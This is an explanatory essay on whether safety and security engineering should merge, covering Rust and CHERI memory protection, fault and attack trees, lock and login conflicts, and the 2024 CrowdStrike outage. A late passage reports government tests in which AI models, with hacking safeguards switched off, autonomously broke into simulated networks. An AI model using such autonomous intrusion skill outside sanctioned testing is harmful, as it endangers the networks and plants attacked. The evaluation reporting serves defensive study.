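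A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, and people have had much longer to search the C code. But even if researchers found a hundred such flaws in the same Rust code, its rate would still be a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

Android's figures on withdrawn changes are more relevant to safety, although nobody has comparable figures for brake computers. Google withdrew medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++. Engineers withdraw changes for any kind of problem, not only faults that an attacker could use, which suggests that Rust code is more reliable in general. The comparison is imperfect because some C++ changes may be to older and more complicated code, though Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size and many of the engineers work in both languages.

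Rust programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe", which allows operations that the compiler can't check, such as writing directly to a hardware address. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust is in such blocks, and the near miss was a buffer overflow in one of them. Android's memory allocator had put inaccessible areas of memory around the buffer, so the overflow crashed the program instead of silently corrupting data.

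Rust software for small controllers can't avoid unsafe blocks, because it needs direct access to hardware and often calls older C code. Yu and colleagues cite a database with over 180 memory corruption vulnerabilities in Rust software, and an estimate that 44.6 per cent of unsafe functions are linked to code from outside Rust. They extended an emulated processor to check Rust's rules across the boundary between Rust and other code, and found eight previously unknown bugs.

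### Using Rust in safety-critical work

Developers of safety-critical software need some assurance that the compiler translates their code correctly. Seidel and Beier report that Ferrous Systems qualified its Rust compiler, Ferrocene, for work up to ASIL D and SIL 4. To do so, the company tested the compiler in specified configurations and showed that the resulting program does what the source code says. Qualification doesn't make any particular program safe. When Seidel and Beier wrote in 2024, it also didn't cover Rust's core library, though they note that C's standard libraries weren't qualified either.

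They also tried replacing part of an existing program. The Cubesat Space Protocol, which OPS-SAT used, is open-source C code that carries messages between a small satellite's computers. Seidel and Beier first fuzzed the code that receives messages and found three previously unknown flaws. A length check was off by one, so a message could still overflow its buffer. The code also used a size field in the incoming message without checking it. Finally, it didn't check whether a request for memory had succeeded, so it could crash when memory ran out. A forged message is the obvious trigger for the second flaw, but memory could run out without an attack.

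Seidel and Beier then rewrote one receiving function in Rust and linked it into the C library, so programs using the library needed no changes. A test program confirmed that it still worked. The rewrite shows that engineers can replace C piece by piece, but the measured security gain came from the fuzzing, which found three flaws and didn't depend on Rust. Seidel and Beier write that the new function doesn't eliminate the security problems, because it still needs unsafe blocks to handle raw memory and call C functions. They think safe Rust would have prevented several of the library's older bugs.

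Safety standards also call for coding rules, and Rust has no full equivalent of MISRA's. *MISRust* (Molz, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines whether the reason for each of the 179 guidelines in MISRA C++:2023 still applies in Rust.

| Result | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| Concern C++ features or libraries that Rust lacks | 57 |
| Enforced by Rust itself, even in unsafe code | 53 |
| Needed even in safe Rust | 22 |
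| Needed only in unsafe Rust | 36 |
| Need rewording for Rust | 11 |

About 61 per cent of the guidelines no longer apply. The 36 that apply again in unsafe code mostly concern classic C problems, such as using freed memory. The 22 that always apply cover problems memory safety doesn't prevent, including rounding errors in calculations with fractions, so a program that never writes outside its memory can still get a dose or braking distance wrong.

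Four analysts made these judgements by hand, and nobody outside the group checked them, so the exact counts could change. Molz and colleagues also left out calls from Rust to C, where many of the hard cases arise.

### When stopping is secure but unsafe

If a Rust program tries to write past the end of a buffer, it "panics", which normally ends the program. An intruder therefore can't use the overflow to change the speed limit from 3,000, leak passwords or run foreign code. Becker and Palczynski accept that a panic protects the program's integrity, but consider it inadequate for embedded software, where the user loses whatever the program was doing. They point to the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed Windows computers around the world in 2024, which they say caused over five billion dollars in damage. They reproduced its error in Rust and argue that using a memory-safe language would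 have led to the same outcome, because the program hadn't checked its input.

Whether that loss is dangerous depends on the machine. After a panic or any other crash, the centrifuge is safe only if its motor coasts when commands stop.

The first Ariane 5 was lost because of how its guidance software responded to an error it had correctly detected. The software was written largely in Ada, which, like Rust, checks for errors as the program runs. No memory was corrupted. A check detected that a number was too large for the space it had to fit into, and the designers had specified the shutdown that followed.

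Like the infusion pump's alarm, a panic gives an intruder an easy way to stop the machine. One 20-byte message would halt the centrifuge, and the device with the new site code would halt it by accident every time it reported.

In the better design, the controller is programmed to reject an overlong message, record it and keep the old limit. Becker and Palczynski suggest a coding rule against reading an array position directly, so that programmers have to specify what happens if the position doesn't exist. Molz and colleagues propose treating panics as unsafe behaviour and restricting them in favour of recoverable errors. Both suggestions come from safety engineering, but they would also make it harder for an intruder to shut down the plant.

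### Hardware that checks every access

Rust helps only with code written or rewritten in it. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) is a processor design that puts the checks into hardware, so owners of large C programs can get much of the protection without rewriting them. A pointer is ordinarily just an address, but on a CHERI processor it also carries the range of memory it may reach, what the program may do there, and a hidden tag that marks it as genuine. The processor checks all of this at every access. The pointer to the centrifuge's message buffer would carry the range 1000 to 1015, and writing to 1016 would cause an exception. If an intruder overwrites a pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the pointer can no longer be used to access memory.

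CHERI's designers don't claim that it withstands physical faults. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026), a master's thesis from KTH in Stockholm, tests what happens when an attacker causes such faults deliberately, for example with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. Schreyer used an emulator, a program that imitates the processor, to flip single bits at chosen moments.

Flipping one bit widened a pointer's range, which made an ordinary buffer overflow work again. Taking over a return address needed one or two flips, depending on the method. Reusing freed memory required clearing one bit in the table that records which memory the program has freed. An attacker could also succeed by making the processor skip a check. A more elaborate published attack failed, partly because it would have needed a separate fault for each of at least eight pointers.

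The emulator put every fault in the right place, so a real attacker would need at least this many. CHERI still made the attacks harder, since they need no faults on an unprotected processor. It remains a strong defence against someone who can only send messages over a network, but it is weaker against someone with physical access to the device.

The same bits can also flip by accident. Schreyer cites a Mozilla engineer's report that about 25,000 of some 470,000 crash reports in one week may have come from bit flips. In the centrifuge, though, an accidental flip that widens the buffer's range does no harm until an overlong message also arrives. An attacker can arrange both, but they would rarely coincide by accident.

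Schreyer recommends using error-correcting memory, adding authentication codes for the extra data in each pointer, repeating the critical checks, and verifying the table of freed memory. Safety engineers have long used error-correcting memory and repeated checks against random faults, so a designer who uses them to protect a controller from cosmic rays also makes it harder to attack. Repeated checks alone won't stop an attacker, though, as the experiments on processors with ASIL D certificates showed.

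## Whether accidents and attacks can be measured on one scale of risk

Error-correcting memory protects a controller against bit flips caused by cosmic rays and by an attacker with a laser. A manager who has to pay for it might ask how much risk it removes in total. An engineer can give a number for cosmic rays, because people have measured how often they flip bits, but nobody has a rate for laser attacks. If accidents and attacks have no common measure of risk, even a single discipline covering all serious losses would have to assess them separately.

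### Targets down to one in a billion

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets in two forms. If a safety function has to act at most once a year, like the fuel depot's cut-off, the target is a probability of failing when needed. If it acts more often or all the time, like a controller that keeps a machine's speed within limits, the target is a number of dangerous failures per hour.

| | Acts at most once a year: fails less often than | Acts more often: dangerous failures per hour, fewer than |
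|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 demand in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 demand in 100 | 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 demand in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Lowest figure anyone may claim for one system | 1 demand in 100,000 | 1 in a billion (10^-9) |

One failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous running. Nobody can wait that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure rates of the parts. They treat failures as random and assume that relays will fail next year about as often as they did in past years. They also multiply the failure probabilities of separate parts, which is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure does not make another's more likely.

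The IEC committee accepts the multiplication only within limits. Its 2025 draft applies the limits in the last row to a whole system, even one with several channels, so a company can't get below them by adding channels.

### Two shutdown systems and one flaw

Suppose a plant makes resin in a reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and the reactor can burst if its cooling water stops. Two separate shutdown systems guard against this. One injects a chemical that stops the reaction, and the other dumps the reactor's contents into a tank of cold water. Each fails once in 1,000 demands, so if they fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands.

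Real systems are never perfectly independent. For example, one fitter might set the temperature sensors wrongly in both systems. If one failure in 50 has a cause that affects both systems, they fail together about once in 50,000 demands, 20 times as often as if their failures were independent. But the plant can estimate the share of failures with a common cause from its maintenance records, and can reduce it by sending a different fitter to each system.

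Now suppose that both systems use the same make of controller, and that a malformed message freezes it. No genuine device sends this message, so the flaw does not appear in the failure records. Someone who knows about the flaw sends the message to both controllers and then stops the cooling pump. The probability that both systems fail on that demand is one. *Safety Versus Security*, a conference paper on nuclear plants by Clements and StJohn-Green, gives a similar example in which an adversary makes all the redundant pumps fail at a coordinated time.

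Buying the second controller from another manufacturer would help protect against attacks, but less than the calculation for random failures implies. The second controller makes a joint random failure 1,000 times rarer, but it may add only another 100 days of work for an attacker who needs 100 days to find a flaw in one controller.

### Why past attacks are a poor guide

If 100 plants have each run the same type of pump for 20 years without a failure, a statistician can say with 95 per cent confidence that the pump fails less than once in about 670 years, because the upper limit on the yearly rate is roughly three divided by the 2,000 pump-years observed. The same plants may also have gone 20 years without an attack on their shutdown systems, but the formula doesn't work for attacks. It assumes a steady rate, and one published method of attack can raise the rate at every plant in the same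 week.

Menon and Vidalis write in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* that the likelihood of a break-in changes with public knowledge of the flaw, the availability of patches and even the time of day, so security engineers may give past data little weight. The data are also incomplete, because a breach can go on for a long time without any visible sign, whereas an accident is usually obvious at once.

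Menon and Vidalis also question the usual formula, in which risk is likelihood multiplied by consequence, because it assumes that the two are independent. If the resin company doubles the size of its reactor, a burst does more harm, but the pump breaks down as often as before. An extortionist, however, can now demand more money and so has more reason to attack.

Finally, an attacker may alter the system that the safety engineers analysed. Clements and StJohn-Green write that safety analysis generally assumes a fully defined design with no uncontrolled changes, while security analysis assumes that an adversary will make such changes. The one-in-1,000 figure for a shutdown system is of little use once an intruder has changed the system's temperature setting.

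### Grading the attacker's means

Security standards mostly avoid these problems by grading what an attacker needs instead of how often attacks happen. Examples are the security levels in IEC 62443 and the points method in ISO/SAE 21434. The resin company can check such a grade by hiring someone to look for flaws in its controller, but it can't check how many people will want to burst its reactor next year.

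A feasibility grade doesn't show how often attacks are likely to occur. A plant near a disputed border and a little-known plant can have identical controllers and grades but face attacks at different rates. A manager who can afford either a better pump or a better firewall also can't compare "low feasibility" with an estimate of one burst in several million years.

### What speaks for a single scale

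By buying one or the other, that manager compares the two risks, even if nobody writes down a number. Supporters of a common scale can reasonably say that a written estimate is better, because other people can challenge it. A probability can also express someone's confidence instead of a count of past events, and insurers who sell cover against cyberattacks have to set prices on some such basis.

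Safety engineers also have little ground to object that attacks can't be measured, because software faults can't be measured either. The IEC draft still lets companies claim a numerical target for software developed by its rules, so a target of one in a billion for a program is partly a convention. It seems odd to put undiscovered bugs on the scale by convention but exclude undiscovered vulnerabilities, which may be the same bugs.

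Accidents and attacks can't be compared on one scale because they trigger bugs in different ways. A reactor's controllers will receive much the same messages next year as they did this year, so a long run without trouble is some evidence that ordinary messages rarely trigger a fault. That record doesn't show how likely an attacker is to trigger one by deliberately sending unusual messages.

### Fault trees and attack trees

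The similar diagrams that Ladkin mentioned are fault trees and attack trees. Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, describe both as hierarchies with an unwanted event at the top and basic events, called leaves, at the bottom. The leaves are component failures in a fault tree and an attacker's individual steps in an attack tree. Gates connect the levels. An AND gate needs all the events below it, and an OR gate needs only one.

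The gates mean the same thing in both trees, but the arithmetic differs. The attack tree below gives effort in days of skilled work, one of several possible measures.

| | Fault tree | Attack tree |
|---|---|---|
| A leaf for the reactor | The pump breaks down once in 20 years | Stealing a contractor's password takes 5 days |
| OR gate | Add the frequencies | Take the cheapest option |
| AND gate | Multiply by the probability of each further failure | Add up the costs |

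In the fault tree, the cooling stops if the pump breaks down or the power fails. If each happens once in 20 years, the cooling stops once in 10 years. The reactor bursts only if both shutdown systems also fail. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the reactor bursts 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.001 times a year, or once in 10 million years.

In the attack tree, the intruder has to get into the plant's network, stop the pump and freeze both controllers. Stealing the contractor's password takes 5 days and bribing an employee takes 30, so the intruder steals the password. Stopping the pump takes a day. Finding a message that freezes the controllers takes 100 days, and the same message works on both. The total is 106 days. If the controllers were of different makes and the second took another 100 days, the total would be 206.

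The fault tree's result is measured in years between accidents and the attack tree's in days of work for an attacker, and no formula converts one into the other.

### A combined tree with the attack as a condition

Engineers can still put accidents and attacks in one fault tree if they treat the attack as a condition and don't estimate how often it occurs. They calculate the probability of the top event once with no intruder, and again assuming that an intruder is already on the network and knows how to freeze the controllers.

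Suppose the resin company is considering replacing the second shutdown system with a spring-loaded relief valve, which has no electronics and also fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Design | With no intruder | With the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems with the same controller | One burst in 10 million years | The reactor bursts |
| One controller and a relief valve | One burst in 10 million years | The reactor bursts in 1 attack out of 1,000 |

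The accident figures give no reason to prefer either design, but the figures for the attack strongly favour the valve, and that comparison doesn't require an estimate of how often intrusions occur.

If the company accepts one burst in 100,000 years, the first design is good enough only if such an intruder appears less than about once in 100,000 years, a claim no evidence could support. The second design is good enough if one appears less than about once in 100 years. That is also a guess, but engineers can argue about it using what has happened at similar plants.

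These figures apply only to the intruder described in the condition. The risk from someone who can walk up to the valve and wedge it shut needs a separate calculation.

### Two attempts from 2025

Soltani and colleagues add a third kind of leaf, for defences that engineers can switch on or off in the model, and call the result an attack-fault-defense tree. They also provide a language for querying the tree, for example to find the smallest combinations of faults and attacks that lead to the top event when certain defences are off.

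Soltani and colleagues apply their method to two real systems. The first, Gridshield, limits the power of electric car chargers when the grid is close to overload. The second is a cloud service from the Argentine company Ascentio Technologies that lets satellite operators use ground stations on demand. One question about this service is whether two human errors are always enough to spoil the data received from a satellite, even with every defence active. Soltani and colleagues formulate such questions but don't report the answers.

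The Gridshield tree is based on consultations with experts and includes no probabilities. Soltani and colleagues still conclude from it that large-scale attacks are unlikely without an insider. Such a tree can show which attacks need an insider, but not how rare insiders are.

For a single number, a company would need something like the model that Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, built for connected cars. It has three parts:

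1. A curve gives the chance that the hardware of a driver assistance system has failed by a certain time, based on an average service life of 12.5 years.
2. Another curve gives the chance that an attack has succeeded. Attackers try more and more often until the defenders release a patch, after which the attempts die away.
3. A **copula**, a function that joins two probability distributions into one, gives the chance that both have happened. It has a setting for how strongly the two are linked.

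The attack data come from a hacking contest in which 48 teams had 72 hours to break into 16 driver assistance systems. They made 161,559 attacks in the first 56 hours, and every team failed. With no successes to count, Li and colleagues assumed a starting chance of success of three in 100,000 per attempt. At that rate, that many independent attempts would have produced about five successes on average, and the chance of none would have been under 1 per cent. The assumed figure therefore looks too high for these systems, unless many of the attempts were near-copies of one another.

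In one set of results, Li and colleagues' model gives a 44 per cent chance of a successful attack within 200 hours and a 0.18 per cent chance of a hardware failure. The chance of both is 0.08 per cent if they are independent, 0.18 per cent with the strongest positive link Li and colleagues tried, and 0.0004 per cent with the strongest negative one. The result can therefore vary by a factor of almost 500 depending on the assumed link. They had no data to estimate that link, since they know of no dataset that records attacks and faults together in one component.

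The joint figure also leaves out the attacks that matter most for safety, because it counts only cases in which the hardware has failed as well. Someone who forges brake messages, for example, needs brakes that work. Li and colleagues' second model covers how attacks make hardware failures more likely, but it excludes persistent attacks meant to cause physical damage. They recommend early patches, which always lower the chance that both failures happen. That result follows from the assumption that attacks die away after a patch. In the second model, an early patch makes a hardware failure more likely if attacks and hardware failures are negatively linked, for example because an attack makes the system switch to a backup.

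### The falling cost of an attack

The 100 days in the reactor's attack tree will go out of date, because artificial intelligence is making attacks cheaper while pumps break down as often as before. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that these two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test involved no industrial controllers or cars. The closest evidence on industrial control comes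 from Cooling Tower, another AISI simulation, which a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved in three of ten attempts, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. AISI's blog lists no test on vehicle software. In real attacks, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI reduce attackers' costs, though the weaknesses they exploit aren't new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). These findings don't give a new figure for the reactor's controller, but they are a good reason to date every feasibility rating. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. At that pace, it would double two or three times between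 a company's yearly reviews of its ratings.

### What data would settle the question

Engineers can check even the lowest targets for hardware failure rates if the fleet is large enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a part fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer needs three billion hours without such a failure. Ten million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate those hours in about ten months.

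An equivalent record for attacks would have to include failed attempts, breaches that owners discovered late, and the number of plants or cars that attackers could have reached. It would also need to cover both faults and attacks on the same components, which would provide the setting that Li and colleagues lacked. Owners have a reason to withhold details of a current incident because, as Menon and Vidalis note, publishing them can help attackers elsewhere.

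A more direct test would be for engineers to estimate the chance that an intruder will reach the safety controllers at each of 1,000 plants in the coming year, and then count the cases. If they estimated one in 20 for each plant, there should be about 50. Attacks would belong on the same scale as stuck valves if such forecasts stayed accurate even in the years after someone published a new method of attack. If the forecasts failed in those years, companies would do better to report grades and conditions.

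Even that test would work only for fairly common events. If each plant had one burst every 100,000 years on average, the forecasters would wait about a century for a single burst among their 1,000 plants.

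## Where safety and security requirements conflict, and whether joint analysis helps

A company has to choose a lock for its chemical store even if it hasn't decided how to measure the risk of attack. The safety engineer wants the door to unlock when the power fails, so that people can get out in a fire. The security engineer wants it to stay locked, because a thief could cut the power. The company has to choose between these requirements whether it treats safety and security as one discipline or two.

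### Four kinds of interaction

Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou distinguished four ways in which safety and security requirements can affect each other, one of which is conflict. Many later writers use their list.

| Interaction | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency | One requirement holds only if the other does | An airbag isn't safe if an intruder can set it off at any time |
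| Mutual reinforcement | A measure taken for one helps the other | A code that proves who sent a message also reveals electrical noise |
| Antagonism | Meeting one makes it harder to meet the other | The door of the chemical store |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | Encrypted payroll records and a relief valve's spring |

The airbag and message code examples come from *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018). They point out that reinforcement can save money, because a car whose messages carry authentication codes no longer needs a separate checksum against noise. But the authentication code then becomes a safety measure, so its software has to be as dependable as the checksum's was. An expired key that makes the brakes reject every message is a safety fault.

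The same code can also work against safety. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a review of joint methods by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević, notes that encrypting a message can delay it beyond a safety limit. Suppose a brake command has to arrive within 10 milliseconds and now takes 8. A code that adds 1 millisecond helps safety by catching garbled commands, but one that adds 3 makes every command late. Which of the four categories a technique falls into therefore depends on the particular design.

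Reinforcement between safety and security doesn't always work in both directions, as Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) observe in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*. A locked cabinet protects a controller from both intruders and accidental knocks, but a splash guard does nothing against an intruder. They conclude that researchers still understand these interactions poorly and want definitions that include the direction and strength of each effect.

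*From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found that researchers concentrate on cases where safety and security harm each other and rarely analyse cases where they support each other. So the number of conflicts in the literature doesn't show how common they are in real projects.

### A door that has to open and stay shut

The company with the chemical store has at least three choices of lock.

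| Lock | Person inside during a fire | Thief outside who cuts the power |
|---|---|---|
| Opens when the power fails | Gets out | Gets in |
| Stays shut when the power fails | Can't get out | Stays out |
| Stays shut, with a mechanical bar that opens the door from inside | Gets out | Stays out |

The lock with the bar does as well as the best alternative on both safety and security, so nobody has to trade protection from fire against protection from theft. The conflict came from how the engineers wrote the requirements. "The door must open" and "the door must stay shut" contradict each other, but "people inside can leave" and "people outside can't enter" don't.

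The push bar solves only part of the problem, because an accomplice inside can still let the thief in and firefighters outside still need a key. If the company has the fire alarm release the lock instead, the thief only has to set off the alarm, as Kolb and colleagues describe. This also complicates the rule that safety always comes first. Asplund, McDermid and colleagues (2018) warn in *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* that if a safety response weakens security, attackers have a reason to endanger safety on purpose.

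Rewording the requirements doesn't resolve the conflict for every valve. Suppose the resin reactor has a valve that empties it into the tank of cold water, and the valve opens whenever it loses its control signal. This is the safe choice because a broken wire might be the first sign of a fire, but it lets an extortionist who can cut the signal ruin a batch of resin at any time. Opening the valve both protects the staff and ruins the batch, so no design gives the safety and security engineers everything they want. The company has to rank the losses, and the valve should open because a burst reactor can kill people while a spoiled batch only costs money. The security engineer can then protect the signal, or require two of three separate signals to fail before the valve opens. The second option makes a false dump harder to cause, but it also makes the valve slightly less likely to open when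 it should.

Few published joint methods help when safety and security requirements conflict. Kolb and colleagues surveyed 14 and tried to model a locked door in each. Only five could represent all four kinds of interaction between safety and security, and none had a measure designed for trade-offs between the two.

### A login screen for a ship's engines

Asplund and colleagues describe a conflict on a real ship, with some details changed. Two of the four researchers worked for Rolls-Royce, and engineers who had used the researchers' method supplied the case. The ship had a control that made its engines more efficient for a short time but wore them out faster. Anyone on board could use it. The security engineers wanted it to require a username and password, with a lockout after repeated wrong attempts.

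The safety engineers realised that the crew might need the control in an emergency, when people mistype passwords and being locked out could endanger the whole crew. They suggested a physical lock on the room instead, so that the crew would deal with access control earlier, under less stress. The teams compared three options.

| Option | Security: likelihood and impact | Safety: likelihood and impact |
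|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | High, high | Low, low |
| Username and password | Low, low | High, high |
| Lock on the room | Medium, medium | Low, low |

Unlike the bar on the store's door, the locked room wasn't the best choice for both safety and security. The password was better for security, partly because it would have recorded who changed the engine setting. The security engineers decided they could accept the loss. A card reader on the room might have restored part of that record, if a broken reader couldn't keep the crew out.

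Asplund and colleagues propose the Cyber Risk Assessment Framework to bring out such clashes early. It has a table that links each security property of data to the safety properties it may affect. A security engineer who wants to add a login looks up "authentication" in the table and sends the safety team the proposal with a list of the linked safety properties. The safety team checks each one and replies in writing. The links rest largely on expert judgement and, according to Asplund and colleagues, still need validation.

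The method also lets security engineers review changes proposed for safety. In the second case, safety engineers found that cables could weaken a fuel tank and proposed a wireless link instead. The change could have let outsiders read data about the tank's contents, but the security engineers accepted it because the link used encryption.

Asplund and colleagues also give a rare figure for how often this happens. In one recent project, 16 per cent of the requirements concerned security, and 5 per cent of those affected safety in unexpected ways, which is 0.8 per cent of all requirements. They estimate that early discussion could save 20 per cent of costs. This figure seems to come from multiplying 0.8 per cent by 25, because reworking software can cost up to 25 times as much as building it. But 25 is the maximum, and the calculation assumes that all of these requirements would otherwise have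 surfaced late and needed complete rework, so the real saving is probably well below 20 per cent. The 0.8 per cent rate is more useful as a rough guide, though it comes from one project.

### A patch that reopens a safety approval

Conflicts over doors and logins arise during design, when changes are fairly cheap. Security patches cause a conflict that recurs throughout a system's life. Every patch changes the software that the safety assessors approved, so somebody has to check whether the approval still holds. Lisova and colleagues found that the joint methods they reviewed generally did not address this problem, and that this might limit the methods' use in practice. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, add that several major patches can come out in less time than it takes to repeat the analyses. The fuel depot that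 needed three months to approve a change to its safety controller could not keep up with patches released that often.

One way round this is to leave the approved software unchanged and put a filter in front of it. If the centrifuge's network had a firewall that dropped messages longer than 16 bytes, nobody could use the buffer overflow from outside, and the controller would keep its approval. But the firewall would also drop every report from the device that adds the four-letter site code. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) uses wrongly blocked messages as its example of a security measure that creates a new safety fault. The safety engineers would still have to analyse the filter, though that should take less time than reapproving the controller.

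Another way is to treat frequent changes as data instead of software. The security company CrowdStrike did this with its Falcon product, and on 19 July 2024 one of these data updates crashed Windows computers around the world, including those of airlines and hospitals.

### The CrowdStrike failure

CrowdStrike's Falcon watches a computer for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, where one error can crash the whole machine. According to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), every new version of the program goes through Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that tell the program which new attack techniques to look for. It considers these files configuration data, so it could send them quickly without certification. Certification covered the program with the files that existed at the time, and later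 files changed what the program did.

The fault came with a new version in February 2024, which could detect attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. It went wrong in four steps:

1. The definition of the new feature listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first few files had a wildcard in the 21st field, meaning "anything matches", so the program never needed to look at the missing input.
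3. On 19 July a new file asked for a particular value in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's checking tool approved it because the tool also assumed that there were 21 inputs.
4. The program tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, took whatever lay beyond the end for an address, and crashed the computer.

This is the same kind of error as in the centrifuge's averaging code, which read five speeds from a message that held four. The program had no bounds check, and CrowdStrike sent the file to customers without trying it on a small group first.

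This Week Health's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* puts the number of affected devices in the millions. By 29 July, ten days after the outages, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) argues that an attacker couldn't have used the bug to take control of a computer. That is the company's own conclusion, though it says others reviewed the work. If it is right, the flaw was a very damaging software fault even though attackers couldn't have exploited it in that way.

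CrowdStrike has since added the bounds check, tests that put a specific value in every field, and a staged release that sends each file to a small group of computers before a larger one. If the first group had been one computer in a thousand, the July file would have crashed thousands of machines instead of millions. Customers can now also choose when to accept new files. This creates a conflict for them, because a hospital that waits a day avoids most faulty files but goes that day without protection against the newest attacks.

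The failure is better evidence of a limit in safety approvals than of a danger inherent in quick security updates. A bounds check and a test of the 21st field would have prevented it without delaying any update. When a safety assessor approves a program that acts on outside data, the approval covers the program's response to bad data only if somebody has tested that response.

### Who has to compare the requirements

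The ship's engineers compared their requirements because their companies wanted them to. In 2019 Ladkin asked colleagues working on IEC 61508 which standard requires anyone to compare requirements and resolve contradictions between them. He imagined an airport with one engineer for availability and another for security. The availability engineer wants the vending machines to be in use as much as possible, so the terminal has to stay open day and night. The security engineer wants it open only when guards are on duty. Both have done their jobs properly, but the airport can't meet both requirements. Ladkin argued that completely separate safety and security analyses obviously couldn't resolve such a contradiction.

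Supporters of separate disciplines can answer that coordination procedures already do this, citing ISO 26262's communication channel, the principles in IEC TR 63069, and the step in its draft replacement where engineers combine both sets of requirements. The nuclear industry has a similar arrangement at a higher level. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory groups on safety and security jointly wrote *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), on what the two fields share and where they differ.

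The answer is only partly convincing, because neither a channel nor a principle in a guidance document names the person who has to resolve a contradiction. *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024) cites research by Bramberger and colleagues, who found that the car industry lacks standards with a structured process for the joint work, so companies have to coordinate several standards themselves. If the ship's security engineers had refused to accept the locked room, none of these procedures would have settled the matter. The draft replacement for IEC TR 63069 comes closest to what Ladkin asked for. Requiring companies to record each conflict and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk would go further, without forcing them to merge their teams.

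### Does joint analysis find more?

Some researchers would rather prevent these conflicts by analysing safety and security together from the start. They have proposed many methods but tested few of them. Lisova and colleagues reviewed 13,711 search results from 2012 to 2017 and kept 33 papers that described a complete method and tried it out in some form. Twenty-six of the methods merged the two analyses, and seven ran them in parallel and then reconciled the results. Fifteen papers included a case study, 12 an example, five only a sketch and one an empirical study. Lisova and colleagues doubted whether merged methods find hazards and vulnerabilities as well as separate ones do. They also thought that a merged analysis might take longer than two separate ones, and that failed methods may never have been published.

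Kolb and colleagues likewise found no large case studies for the 14 methods they surveyed, though many exist for safety and security separately. The tree-based examples had at most 24 gates, the points where branches join.

Existing comparisons mostly set one joint method against another. Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, tried three joint methods on an autonomous boat. *A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* applied two methods to a conceptual autonomous ship, giving each to an independent team so that neither could borrow the other's findings. That was a sensible precaution, but with one team per method, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from the method or the team.

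In *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA*, Torkildson, Li and Johnsen (2019) returned to the autonomous boat and used STPA-Sec, the method that begins with the losses a company can't accept. They found more safety risks when they did the security analysis before the safety analysis rather than after it. They also found that STPA-Sec worked best with a threat analysis that follows the flow of data through the system.

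IEC TR 63069 also starts with security, but then tells safety engineers to assume that the security measures are effective. An analyst who assumes this has little reason to consult a list of attacks, so the boat study supports starting with security but not making that assumption. The study also casts some doubt on the draft replacement, which begins with safety. But it is a single study that covered one boat and compared only two versions of joint analysis.

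Hänninen and colleagues' work on mining vehicles comes closer to testing joint analysis against the usual practice, but it also had no separate security analysis for comparison.

### The SAFT-GT quadcopter study

The most elaborate recent attempt is SAFT-GT, a set of tools that automatically builds combined fault and attack trees for machines that reconfigure themselves while running. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents the tools using the example of a small quadcopter that might search a field for hidden animals before the harvest. The worst outcome in this example is that the drone flies into a person.

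An engineer draws an ordinary fault tree, with events such as a broken rotor or lost control messages, and marks the events an attacker could also cause. The tools then list the software on the drone's control computer, look it up in a public database of known vulnerabilities, and add the relevant ones to the tree. Finally, they calculate the average time until the accident.

For the attacks, the calculation uses a published score that estimates how likely someone is to exploit a given vulnerability. The tools assume that the probability of a successful attack reaches this score after 30 days. The attack rate λ per day is therefore

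λ = −ln(1 − score) / 30

A score of 0.1 gives a rate of 0.0035 per day, or one success in about 285 days on average. If the drone has two such vulnerabilities and either is enough, the average falls to about 142 days.

The score reflects attacks worldwide, not attacks on this drone specifically, so the figure of 285 days means little by itself. Pekaric and colleagues accept this and use the result only to see whether the risk rises or falls when the drone's software changes or someone publishes a new vulnerability. They also note that experts don't agree on how to combine the probabilities of faults and attacks.

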